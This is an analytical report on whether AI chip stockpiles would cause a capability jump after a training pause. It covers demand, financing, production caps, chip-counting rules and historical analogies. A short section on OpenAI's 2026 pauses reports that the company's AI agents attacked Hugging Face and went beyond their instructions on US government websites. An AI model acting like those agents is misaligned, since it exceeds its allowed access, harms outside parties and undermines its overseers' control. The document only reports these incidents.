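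A pause would also give developers time to prepare data. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI development, considers a pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. It warns that companies could generate training data and save it for later. The group suggests forbidding companies to train on customer data or buy data that other companies' AI systems produced, and using auditors and whistleblowers to enforce the ban.

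Experiments are harder to do in advance. Before a large run, developers test their methods at several smaller sizes, because a mistake at full size can waste billions of dollars. If the limit had kept them from training anything larger than the pre-pause models, they would have no experience with sizes between those and the new run. They might have to adjust how they divide a model among millions of chips, or find that training becomes unstable. Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the time from starting a project to releasing a product, even without an interruption.

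These tests would run quickly on a large stockpile. With 6.5 million H100e, a developer could repeat the last pre-pause run in a week and complete one three times as large in three weeks. Designing the tests and studying the results would probably take longer than running them. The first much larger model seems more likely to arrive several months after a pause ends than within weeks, though a developer who had planned for the end date could shorten the delay.

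Reinforcement learning could use a lot of the new compute even if text ran short, because models learn from their own attempts. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding it at its recent pace for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. A stockpile of chips would ease that limit. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning reaches at most 20% of the chips' peak speed, so by their assumption the number of operations would rise less than the number of chips, though the chips would still be doing useful training.

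### More copies of existing models

The stockpile would also let companies run more copies of the models they already had. A developer that, like OpenAI, split its compute evenly between research and inference could run twice as many copies immediately if it stopped all research and moved those chips to inference. If its compute then grew in line with the stock, it could run about 5 times as many after two years of flat chip output, or 11 times as many after two years of growing output. The increase could be larger, because the newest chips are better at inference than their H100e count suggests.

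More efficient software would add to this. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Much of that drop probably came from training smaller models to match older, larger ones, and some versions of a pause would restrict such training.

Extra copies of a model increase the total work it does, though they don't enable it to do tasks that were beyond it. Thousands of copies can try different approaches to the same problem, write software or do research, including on AI. A pause in training would therefore limit the best model's ability much more than AI's overall effect on the economy.

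The first new model after the pause could also go into wide use almost immediately, because the chips that trained it could run it. A bigger model takes more computation per word, so a given stock of chips can run fewer copies. If model size grows as the square root of training compute, the 13-fold run would produce a model 3.6 times as large. If the stock had grown to 2.6 times its old size, it could run about 70% as many copies of the new model as the old stock could run of the old model. Designs that use only part of the model for each word would raise that percentage.

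### The same date without a pause

People who plan for a pause disagree about how much this matters. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a 2026 forum post about preparing for one, lists as open questions whether stockpiled compute would create an overhang and whether that would be dangerous. The answer depends on what the first model after the pause is compared with. It would look like a leap compared with the last model before the pause, but probably ordinary or slightly behind compared with the model that would have existed on the same date without a pause.

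A pause would not increase the stock of chips. Without a pause, two more years of fivefold annual growth would make the largest training run 25 times as big by January 2029. That run would need 12.5 million H100e, or 4.5% of the 279 million in the growing case. The first run after the pause could use the same share of the stock and be just as big. Its developer would have less experience with large models and perhaps worse software, so the resulting model would more likely be weaker than stronger.

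Companies might commit a larger share of their chips than in a normal year if several could start on the same day and each feared losing the race. In the growing case, a run using 10% of the stock would be 56 times as large as the last pre-pause run, more than twice the unpaused trend. But the cost and the number of chips needed make this unlikely for the first run.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the catch-up formally, following a leading laboratory from the point where AI automates software engineering to the point where it surpasses top human experts at almost everything. In Gan's model, research speed depends on the current AI's capability multiplied by the square root of the compute available for research. That compute doubles every six months, whether or not the laboratory is paused.

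Without a pause, the whole period lasts 18 months. If the laboratory waits for a year at the beginning, its compute quadruples and it then does research twice as fast as it would have at the same capability. Under Gan's equations, it finishes 23.2 months after the starting date. The year's pause therefore delays the end by only about five months, and the development itself takes 11 months instead of 18. However, the paused laboratory is never ahead of where it would have been without the pause.

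In Gan's scenario, the laboratory's compute grows faster than the stock is likely to. If it grew 1.8-fold during the year, as the stock would with flat output, research would resume about 1.3 times as fast as without a pause. With growing output, research would resume about 1.5 times as fast. In both cases, the catch-up would be slower than in Gan's scenario, and the pause would delay the final result by more than five months.

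It is less clear whether faster progress afterwards makes a pause dangerous. In Gan's scenario, the year-long pause at the start lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to just over 70%, even if researchers learn nothing from it. This is because the laboratory waits while its models are still fairly safe, then spends less time with each of the more dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk because the laboratory spends the waiting time with a more dangerous model. The 75% comes from an AI Futures Project example and is not a measurement.

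The result for an early pause relies on Gan's assumption that the danger of moving to a more capable model depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. People who worry about an overhang dispute this because they fear having too little time to respond. Gan accepts that the conclusion could reverse if risk rises more than in proportion to speed.

Under the fivefold trend, developers would need about 19 months to increase training compute 13-fold, and they would release several models along the way. With 6.5 million H100e available after a pause, they could train one model as large as the last, another three times as large, and a third 13 times as large in about four months of computing. A developer could stop to examine each model, but a competitor might not. A limit that rose in steps, as Finke suggests, would restore some of the time between models.

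The growing stock would also cause a problem during the pause, because the longer chip production continued unrestricted, the faster a country that broke the agreement could catch up. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause, with one six months behind the other. If the one behind secretly broke the agreement at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. After two years it would need less than 6, because its compute would have kept growing, and the leading country would have that much less time to notice and respond. If the leader's response time stays fixed in this example, neither country can be sure of deterring the other after about 19 months unless monitoring becomes cheaper or the two sides do more safety research together. The 19-month figure is illustrative, but the direction of the change follows from the growth in compute.

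## Whether chip output would continue through a pause

A training pause would remove one of the reasons to buy AI chips. If buyers ordered fewer, factories would eventually make fewer, and the stockpile would be smaller than projected. People who fear a jump after a pause tend to assume that chip supply would keep improving, while their critics expect it to slow with the rest of the industry.

### The dispute over demand

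In a 2023 essay opposing a pause, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that the computing power used for AI would jump when a pause ended. Most proposals at the time covered only software. Belrose thought governments would find it much harder to stop work on better chips, because graphics processors have so many uses outside AI. The amount of computation a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computation after a ten-year pause, and developers could use all of the improvement at once. Lifting the limit gradually would soften the jump, but Belrose doubted that politicians would manage to do so.

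At Belrose's rate, chips would improve only 1.7-fold over two years, while the stock would grow 2.6-fold even with flat output. For a short pause, the argument therefore depends more on companies continuing to buy chips than on engineers improving them.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024), a LessWrong post written in August 2023, disputes the assumption that chip supply would continue through a pause. It argues that a pause would reduce demand for the chips, algorithms, and supporting infrastructure (including software tools and skilled teams) that better models require. Companies would then invest less in chip design and new factories, and fewer people would enter the field. The post also cites the chip shortage of 2023. If manufacturers expanded cautiously during a boom, they would presumably be more cautious after their best-known customers stopped training larger models.

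Several readers replied that pausing only the largest training runs would reduce chip orders very little. One expected existing commitments to sustain investment in chip research for a few years, and thought robots running current models would need a lot of hardware. Another estimated that 90% of the overhang problem would remain, because current models were already valuable and factory capacity limited chip supply more than demand did. The same reader thought some companies would have a reason to invest more, because newcomers could use the pause to catch up with the leaders and then race them when it ended.

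A third reader calculated that the first run after a three-year pause could be 32,000 times as large as the last one before it. The reader multiplied a 64-fold improvement in hardware by a 64-fold improvement in software and an 8-fold increase in spending. The hardware figure comes from a fourfold gain between two gaming cards, repeated three times in three years. At the 30% yearly improvement that Epoch AI measures for AI chips, hardware would improve only 2.2-fold over the three years. With software improving threefold a year and the same increase in spending, the first run would be less than 500 times as large.

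The post's author answered that Nvidia obviously plans production around expected demand, and asked whether AI companies would keep raising their spending through a ten-year pause. That reply is good for a ten-year pause but weaker for a two-year one. Existing factories cost little to run compared with what they cost to build, so their owners would go on making chips as long as someone would pay a reasonable price. But investors have to believe in demand several years ahead before they fund new factories. A loss of confidence would therefore stop output from growing well before it made output fall.

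### How many orders depend on training

Little of the world's AI computing power goes directly to work that a training-only pause would forbid. Final training runs at a company like OpenAI take around 1% of the compute in operation. Even if the pause stopped all research at the five leading developers, and each used half its compute for research as OpenAI does, it would free only about 19%.

These companies account for a larger share of new orders than of the existing stock, because they are growing faster than the rest of the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. The increase equals about 10% of the computing power sold in 2025. If OpenAI reached 7 million by the end of 2026, and 30 million H100e were sold that year, its growth would equal about 18% of sales. If Anthropic's compute also grew fourfold, in line with its spending,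 the two companies' combined growth would equal nearly 30% of sales.

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share of the world's AI compute to keep rising, perhaps substantially within a few years. The later a pause begins, the more chip orders will depend on companies whose plans the pause would disrupt.

A pause wouldn't cancel all of those orders, since the same companies also need chips to serve customers, and in 2026 they didn't have enough. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that chip production had become a binding limit on the growth of AI computing power. Demand had exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts, and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. In December 2025, a Micron executive quoted by Epoch AI described the memory shortage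 as the worst mismatch between supply and demand in 25 years in the industry.

Ordinary users noticed the shortage too. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic's subscribers began to hit their usage limits sooner at busy times, and that the company stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant, Codex, rose to four million developers a week. The two products compete for the same chips, so OpenAI was in effect choosing between them. During a pause, some of the chips now used for research could relieve this shortage immediately, and new chips would still find buyers.

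### Could existing models keep the chips busy?

Waiting customers would absorb new chips for a while, but even if output stayed flat, the stock would grow 1.8-fold in the first year of a pause and a further 1.4-fold in the second. Use of AI would have to grow at about those rates to keep the chips as busy as before, or faster if software improvements let each chip serve more people.

Use has recently grown much faster than that. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that use was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve it was growing 3.4-fold. To judge whether demand had caught up with supply, Epoch calculated how much text the world's Blackwell chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights are public. It modelled the time each chip spends on arithmetic and on moving data, then adjusted the calculation to match 111 real test runs.

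One estimate is that the chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. A token is a word or a piece of one. The range is wide because the rate depends on how much the model has to read before it answers. The high figure is for requests of 8,000 tokens, and the low one is for requests of 128,000, which are common when an AI agent works through a large body of code.

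To estimate demand, the researchers imagined that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. These roughly 14 million engineers would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. At the upper end, software engineering alone would need eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply for long requests, but at the lower end the chips would have plenty of spare capacity.

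The upper end is too high to count as demand that customers would pay for. It assumes that each of 14 million engineers uses $300 worth of tokens a day, reportedly the limit for some Apple engineers, which comes to about $1.5 trillion a year. The lower end, based on average use at Meta, comes to about $60 billion a year at the same price per token. Companies were spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, so revenue from engineers using existing models at Meta's rate would cover only a small part of that. Other users would have to pay for the rest, or investors would have to expect much higher revenue later.

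Actual revenue has been growing very fast from a lower base. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. More than 1,000 business customers were spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as two months earlier. Some of that growth would probably continue without new models, because many companies take years to adopt a technology that already works. But Anthropic also released better models over the same period, and its revenue doesn't show how much of the growth they caused.

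The best argument against lasting demand is that the shortage may have had a narrow cause. In *Ways to think about token pricing* (July 2026), Evans attributes it to sudden success in essentially one use, software development. He considers it temporary because companies are spending a trillion dollars or more on data centers and models need less and less computation for the same work. He also suspects that competition will leave AI developers with little power to set prices.

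A pause could make that last problem worse for the leaders. If OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't release more capable models, competitors under the same limit would have time to catch up. Prices would fall, and customers would use more AI but might spend less on it in total. Existing chips would stay in use, but money to buy more would run short.

### Commitments and financing

Long contracts would delay any drop in orders. Broadcom has agreed to supply future generations of Google's TPUs through 2031, and Anthropic is due to receive about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027. According to CRN, Broadcom has also arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

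At about 1 kilowatt per H100e, 20 gigawatts would run about 20 million H100e. That is a quarter of what factories would make in two years if output stayed flat, or about a tenth if output kept growing 2.5-fold a year. More efficient chips would raise both shares.

These plans are less firm than they sound. By September 2026, investors had completed only the first $35 billion of the financing, which covers 1 gigawatt already under construction. At the same cost, the other 19 gigawatts would require about $665 billion more. Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* reports, citing Broadcom's filing, that Anthropic's access to the additional TPUs depends on its continued commercial success. If a pause hurt Anthropic's sales, the contract might not guarantee the orders.

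Most purchases go through a few much larger companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five have large businesses besides AI, so they could keep paying for chips through a bad year. But in June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their combined capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding, so their spending would depend more on investors' expectations.

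Those expectations weakened in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5% on 5 November, and an index of chip makers' shares fell by a quarter over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the result of the US midterm elections would slow data center construction.

The fall in share prices shows that investors can lose confidence quickly even while developers are releasing better models. It doesn't measure how they would react to a general training pause, because none was in force or expected at the time, but a pause that began in January 2027 would start with investors already nervous. Share prices are also a poor guide to current chip output, because they reflect profits expected over many years and factories are filling orders placed months ago. If the fall reduces chip purchases, the effect will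 appear in sales figures for 2027.

Even a large loss of orders would leave a substantial stockpile. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped adding compute when the pause began, nobody else bought the chips, and output fell by 30%, factories would make 28 million H100e a year instead of 40 million. After two years the stock would be 106 million, or 2.1 times its starting size, compared with 2.6 times if output stayed flat. Whether output keeps growing matters much more, since continued growth would multiply the stock by 5.6.

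Chip output still seems likely to grow in the first year of a training-only pause, because memory and packaging plants that are nearly finished would open and customers are waiting for the chips. From the second year, growth would depend on factories that investors hadn't yet funded, and a lasting pause would give them good reason to hesitate. For a two-year pause, output between the flat and growing cases is a better guess than either one. Output probably wouldn't fall below the flat case unless the industry also had a financial crisis.

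### Past interruptions in other technologies

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical evidence of overhangs. He examined several hundred graphs from two collections. One contained 21 case studies of technological progress, and the other had 135 entries, most tracking a technology's cost and production over time. He looked for a steady trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. He counted this pattern as an overhang only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and improved inputs explained the catch-up. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

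Heninger said he knew of no good examples. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get those engines, cars broke the record repeatedly from 1963 to 1965. The record still didn't quite return to its old trend, and progress soon stopped again.

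Other cases that looked promising had different explanations. Progress in optical cables stalled and then caught up, but a technical problem that required three design changes at once caused the delay. Manufacturing methods improved while the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but Heninger couldn't find comparable cost data for that period. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

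A reader proposed naval treaties as another case. The great powers limited their battleships by agreement from the early 1920s until 1936. During the Second World War, the US aircraft carrier force grew more than eightfold by the reader's count, which weights small carriers at 30% of large ones. Aircraft had kept improving, so each new carrier was also more useful than an older one.

Heninger then examined data on the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The data seemed to show an overhang for the US navy between the wars, and possibly for Italy's, but not for any other great power. He came to distrust the data after talking to the blogger who writes Naval Gazing. The figures mixed warships with support vessels and sometimes appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten. The blogger also argued that the growth came from wartime spending, and that the United States would have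 built a great many ships in any war with Japan, with or without earlier treaties.

The absence of clear examples in "several hundred graphs" is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because most technologies never had the kind of interruption that could produce an overhang, in which an outside limit stops progress, the main input keeps improving, and the limit is later removed. Of the few that did, one partly caught up, one has no usable cost data, and the naval case is disputed. Heninger's search shows that such pauses are rare but reveals little about what usually follows them.

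One of his explanations is that racing cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the interruption in racing couldn't slow engine development. AI developers, by contrast, are major customers for AI chips. Their spending also supports companies earlier in the supply chain, since AI chips took roughly nine tenths of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. A collapse in AI spending would badly hurt those suppliers.

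But Heninger was considering a ban on all progress in AI capabilities. A training-only pause would let companies keep selling their existing models, and training the largest models uses only a small share of the chips. Such a pause is therefore closer to the racing cars than his comparison suggests, as long as buyers don't need the prospect of better models to justify their chip orders.

AI developers could also use extra compute more easily than car builders could use jet engines. Putting a jet engine in a car required a new vehicle, and several years passed between the first private sales of the engines and the new records. AI developers would already have the chips installed and running, so they could start using the extra compute within days, though they would still need data and experiments for a much larger model.

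Another reason Heninger gives to doubt a sudden jump is that governments rarely remove a restriction completely on a set date. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference the next year replaced the halt with detailed rules. Regulators later relaxed some of them, but the field remained more restricted than before 1974. If an AI pause ended the same way, developers with a large stockpile of chips might still not be free to use all of it for one model.

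### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its own training twice in 2026. The first pause followed an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the pause in August, when the company also announced new monitoring rules. Under these rules, staff must pause a training run immediately if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

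The second stop affected OpenAI's most capable models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company was reviewing cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it had more safeguards and that it expected to pause again. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that the stop lasted 11 days.

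At a rate of 40 million H100e a year, the world's chip companies sold about 1.2 million H100e in those 11 days, which is about as much compute as Anthropic used for all purposes at the end of 2025. These sales added nearly 3% to the world's stock of compute while training of OpenAI's largest models was paused.

The calculation shows how fast compute accumulates, but the episode is almost useless as a test of whether a pause would reduce demand for chips. Chips take one or two quarters to go from sale to use, so those delivered in late September were ordered long before. OpenAI's competitors kept training, and OpenAI had said it would start again. A company that expects to resume within weeks has no reason to cancel orders for chips it will need the following year.

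The first stop is slightly more informative, because Broadcom's September forecast, reported by Constellation Research, came after it and still showed AI chip revenue rising. Evidently the two-week interruption hadn't made Broadcom expect fewer sales. We can't tell whether a longer one would without seeing how buyers behave when most leading developers have stopped for several quarters and nobody knows when they will be allowed to resume.

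## How much a production cap would shrink the jump

If chip output fell to half its late-2026 rate for a two-year pause, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 1.8-fold, compared with 2.6-fold at the full rate and 5.6-fold if output kept growing as before. Weaker demand probably wouldn't reduce output that much, so governments would have to cap production. Several proposals would let them do so, but those that allow some production don't specify how much.

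### What the proposals would limit

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules on chips. Its governing council, at first just the United States and China, could limit the world's yearly production of AI chips while allowing for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". The aim is to stop any country from building up so many chips, or so much spare factory capacity, that it could leave the agreement and develop superintelligence before others could react. The draft doesn't specify a limit. The council acts only by consensus, so either country could block a cap.

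Another clause might cut output sooner, by requiring any factory that inspectors couldn't yet monitor to stop making AI chips until monitoring was in place. If monitoring took six months to set up everywhere and output then returned to its old rate, factories would make 60 million H100e in two years instead of 80 million, and the stock would grow 2.2-fold. Scher and colleagues also mention banning all new AI chips if monitoring proved impossible, but they prefer to let production continue because the chips would be useful for running existing models.

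Al Ramiah and colleagues propose quotas on chip production, like those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets each year for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate use. Governments would agree on quotas, divide them among their chipmakers and license production. Inspectors would compare each factory's records with what it shipped. Governments could adjust the quotas as hardware stockpiles grew, which would be useful during a pause. This proposal has no production figure either. The thresholds it quotes apply to the size of a training run or the speed of a chip cluster.

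Two other proposals would restrict the use of chips but not their production. PauseAI campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Its *Building the Pause Button* lists the companies that chip production depends on, including ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It proposes that governments require new firmware, the basic software built into a chip, that would stop the chip after a set amount of work unless its owner had a license. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that an international agency limit the computation that AI systems may use and lower the limit if algorithms improve.

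Some campaigners want to end production of AI chips for data centers. Theirs is the only proposal here with a definite production figure, which is zero. The chips already in data centers would stay in service.

### Freezing, halving or stopping output

Since the texts don't specify how strict a cap should be, the table compares several levels for a two-year pause that starts in January 2027. All the figures are calculations based on the same starting values as before, a stock of 50 million H100e and output of 40 million a year.

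| Output during the pause | Final stock (million H100e) | Multiple of starting stock | Increase in orders of magnitude | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing 2.5 times a year | 279 | 5.6× | 0.75 | 8 months |
| Frozen at the starting rate | 130 | 2.6× | 0.41 | 4 months |
| Half the starting rate | 90 | 1.8× | 0.26 | 3 months |
| A quarter of the starting rate | 70 | 1.4× | 0.15 | 2 months |
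| None | 50 | 1× | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column gives each multiple as a power of ten, so a tenfold increase is 1 and a hundredfold increase is 2. This scale is better for judging a jump in capability because each tenfold increase in training compute tends to bring a similar improvement. The last column converts the multiple into months of progress at the 2019–2025 rate, using the link between compute and time horizons described earlier. This conversion assumes that the first training run after the pause uses the same share of the stock as the last one before it.

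Freezing output removes 0.33 of the jump's 0.75 orders of magnitude, or 44%. It prevents a larger share of the new chips, 149 million of the 229 million H100e that factories would otherwise have added, or 65%. The percentages differ because the 80 million H100e that factories still make under a freeze are added to a small stock, raising it from 50 to 130 million, a factor of 2.6. The other 149 million would have raised it from 130 to 279 million, a factor of 2.1.

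Any cap stricter than a freeze on production would reduce chipmakers' current sales. At the B200's price of about $15,000 per H100e, halving output would cut sales by roughly $300 billion a year. Customers would bear part of that cost, because scarcity would raise chip prices. In May 2026, with no cap in place, CNAS warned that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists.

A freeze shrinks the jump more in a long pause than in a short one, because it stops growth that would have compounded. It cuts the jump by about 30% after one year, 44% after two and 53% after three.

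These percentages depend on how fast output would have grown without the cap. Growth of 1.8-fold a year is plausible if investors became more cautious, and at that rate the stock would have reached about four times its starting size in two years. Freezing output would then remove only about a third of the jump. If output would have stayed flat anyway, the freeze would not shrink the jump, but it would still keep output from growing if demand later recovered.

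A production cap below what factories could make would probably reduce chip sales immediately, at least in the first year, because chipmakers couldn't meet demand in 2026.

The formula in the draft agreement would be much stricter than a freeze if governments applied it literally. It allows only enough production to replace old chips and provide "modest expansion". If chips last six years, few would need replacing before 2029, because companies sold so few before 2023. If "modest expansion" meant growth of 5% a year, factories could make about 2.5 million H100e a year, a sixteenth of the starting rate, and the stock would grow by only 10% in two years.

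A council might instead assume that a sixth of the stock needs replacing every year and allow 8.3 million H100e of new chips a year. If owners kept using the old chips, the stock would grow by a third in two years. To prevent this, the council could allow new chips only as old ones were destroyed. The draft already counts a broken or surplus chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

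Even after a full halt to production, the computing power in use would keep rising unless the halt also stopped companies from installing chips they had already bought. If chips take two quarters to go from sale to use, only 32 million of the 50 million H100e would be running on the day the pause began, and the total in use would grow 1.6-fold as companies installed the rest. With a one-quarter lag, it would grow about 1.25-fold.

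A cap also affects how quickly the stock grows after the pause. With uncapped growth, factories would be making 250 million H100e a year by January 2029, enough to match the pre-pause stock every ten weeks. If production had been frozen, that would take 15 months. This difference would last only if the cap had also discouraged companies from building factories, because otherwise they could have new plants ready when it ended. Scher and colleagues would require the council's approval for every sale of chipmaking equipment, because a factory can produce chips for many years.

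### The cost of starting late

Governments might agree on a training pause well before they agree on a production cap. In the meantime, factories could keep making chips and expanding.

If output grew 2.5-fold a year and then stopped six months into the pause, factories would have added 25 million H100e. The stock would be 1.5 times its original size, slightly more than if governments had cut output to a quarter on the first day and kept it there for two years. A halt after 12 months would leave 2.3 times the original stock, and a halt after 18 months 3.6 times.

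A late freeze must also specify the rate at which it holds production. After six months of growth, output would be 63 million H100e a year. Holding it there for the remaining 18 months would bring the stock to 3.4 times its starting size, compared with 2.6 times if the freeze had begun immediately. If the late freeze instead returned output to its January 2027 rate, the stock would reach 2.7 times its starting size. Choosing the earlier reference date would therefore avoid nearly all of the extra growth caused by the delay.

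Basing the cap on past output would also remove a reason for companies to rush to expand production. If they expected the cap to depend on output in the month it took effect, each would want to expand before then to secure a larger quota. They probably couldn't expand much in a few months, since new factories take years to build, but they could delay retiring old production lines or move capacity from other products to AI chips.

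### Counting chips or computing power

A cap on the number of chips would be simpler to write and inspect than a cap on computing power, but much weaker. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading systems and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year. Together, these increased the systems' computing power about 2.6-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold growth in worldwide output.

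If governments froze the number of chips made each year but performance per chip kept rising 1.6-fold a year, factories would add 133 million H100e in two years. The stock would grow 3.7-fold, compared with 2.6-fold under a freeze on computing power, so the cap would remove about 25% of the jump instead of 44%. If governments halved the number of chips made each year, the stock would still grow 2.3-fold.

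Google's TPUs are a more extreme example. By You's figures, their computing power grew about 2.5-fold in a year while their number barely rose. If a quota had frozen the number of TPUs in 2025, Google could have gained almost as much computing power as it did.

If designers could sell only a fixed number of chips, they would also have a reason to put more into each one. Nvidia's Blackwell already contains two large pieces of silicon, so regulators setting a quota would have to specify whether it counted as one chip or two.

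The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite, dealt with a similar problem by limiting the displacement of warships, a measure of their size. Their draft also defines an H100-equivalent, as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It uses this unit only to decide which groups of chips need monitoring, but a production cap could use it too.

A cap measured in H100e would still not count improvements in memory or in the links between chips. Li's index of inference performance shows how large these improvements can be. Designers would focus on whatever the cap didn't count, and buyers would pay for those improvements, as Chinese companies did when they bought Nvidia's H20 despite its slowness.

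A cap would be harder to evade if it counted several features of a chip at once. In a letter to the US Commerce Department about chip sales to China, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) listed four features that export officials already measure: processing performance, performance relative to chip size, the speed of connections to other chips, and the speed of memory. The committee also wanted officials to estimate how much computing power China would have in total and set limits with that total in mind.

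The draft agreement applies a similar idea to clusters. Owners must declare a cluster if it exceeds either the computing power or the memory of 16 H100s. It would take seven B300s to exceed the limit on computing power, but only five to exceed the limit on memory. A production cap with two such limits would be stricter for chips with unusually large memories, which are the ones that H100e undercounts most.

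### Production outside the cap

Some production would probably escape a cap, because a country might refuse to join, a company might break the rules, or a chip might fall outside the legal definition. The next table shows the final stock as a multiple of the starting stock when part of the industry escapes the cap and that part's output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Share of starting output outside the cap | Rest frozen | Rest halved | Rest stopped |
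|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6× | 1.8× | 1.0× |
| 3% | 2.7× | 1.9× | 1.1× |
| 10% | 2.9× | 2.2× | 1.5× |
| 25% | 3.3× | 2.7× | 2.1× |

The 3% row roughly matches what would happen if China's chipmakers stayed outside the cap. Huawei's share of output was about 3% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. This case is worth considering because Al Ramiah and colleagues don't include China in their examples of countries that might set quotas.

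Huawei would struggle to make up for the chips lost to a cap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, more than the paper considered likely. Even then, Huawei's computing power would equal only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. US and allied export controls keep Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the equipment needed to make more advanced chips. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is therefore a generous assumption for China.

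A production cap without China would change the balance between countries much more than the world total. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, which would be about 5 million H100e at the start of the pause. If every other country stopped production and China's 3% of output kept growing, its factories would add about 7 million H100e in two years. The world's stock would rise by 14%, but China's would more than double, raising its share of the total from about 10% to 21%. US officials would be unlikely to accept a full halt on those terms, so a strict cap needs China's participation more than a mild one does.

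The 10% row is closer to what might happen if the rules covered only the best-known designers, because Epoch AI thinks its dataset may miss nearly 10% of the world's AI computing power. In the 25% row, a quarter of output escapes the cap, which is slightly more than Google's share at the end of 2025. If that much escaped and kept growing, halving the rest of production would shrink the jump less than a freeze that covered everyone.

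Even a small leak could supply one developer. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million Nvidia H200 chips by January 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that this many chips would provide about as much computing power as one laboratory the size of OpenAI has. That is 5% of a year's output at the starting rate. A smuggler who diverted that many chips would add only 4% to the world's stock, but could carry out four training runs at once, each as large as the last one before the pause.

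### Are there already enough chips?

Some people who are concerned about the danger from AI doubt that a production cap would do much, because they expect existing chips to be enough for a system far more capable than any human. They have a good argument, since the last training run before the pause used about 1% of the existing stock. Colossus 2 alone could complete a run three times as large in 90 days, or one 12 times as large in a year.

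The existing chips are far more than enough to reach Scher and colleagues' training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 500,000 H100e could do so in under an hour. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Adding many new, well-monitored chips would make the old ones a smaller share of the total without making them any safer. Their draft therefore relies mainly on inspecting chips, with the production limit as a secondary measure.

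The next table shows how large the jump would still be under a cap once other changes are included. It gives the size of the first run after a two-year pause as a multiple of the last run before the pause. The final column multiplies the increase in compute by nine, because software would improve ninefold in two years at the recent rate of threefold a year.

| Output during the pause | Run uses 1% of the stock, as before | Run uses 5% of the stock | 5% of the stock and better software |
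|---|---|---|---|
| Growing 2.5 times a year | 5.6× | 28× | 250× |
| Frozen at the starting rate | 2.6× | 13× | 117× |
| Half the starting rate | 1.8× | 9× | 81× |
| A quarter of the starting rate | 1.4× | 7× | 63× |
| None | 1× | 5× | 45× |

If developers can use 5% of the stock, a full halt to chip production removes about half of the jump, measured in orders of magnitude. If software also improves, a full halt removes less than a third of the jump, and freezing output removes only 14%. A single improvement in model design could matter more than two years of chip production. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed to train a model by a factor of 7.2, while growth in the stock over an uncapped two-year pause would contribute a factor of 5.6.

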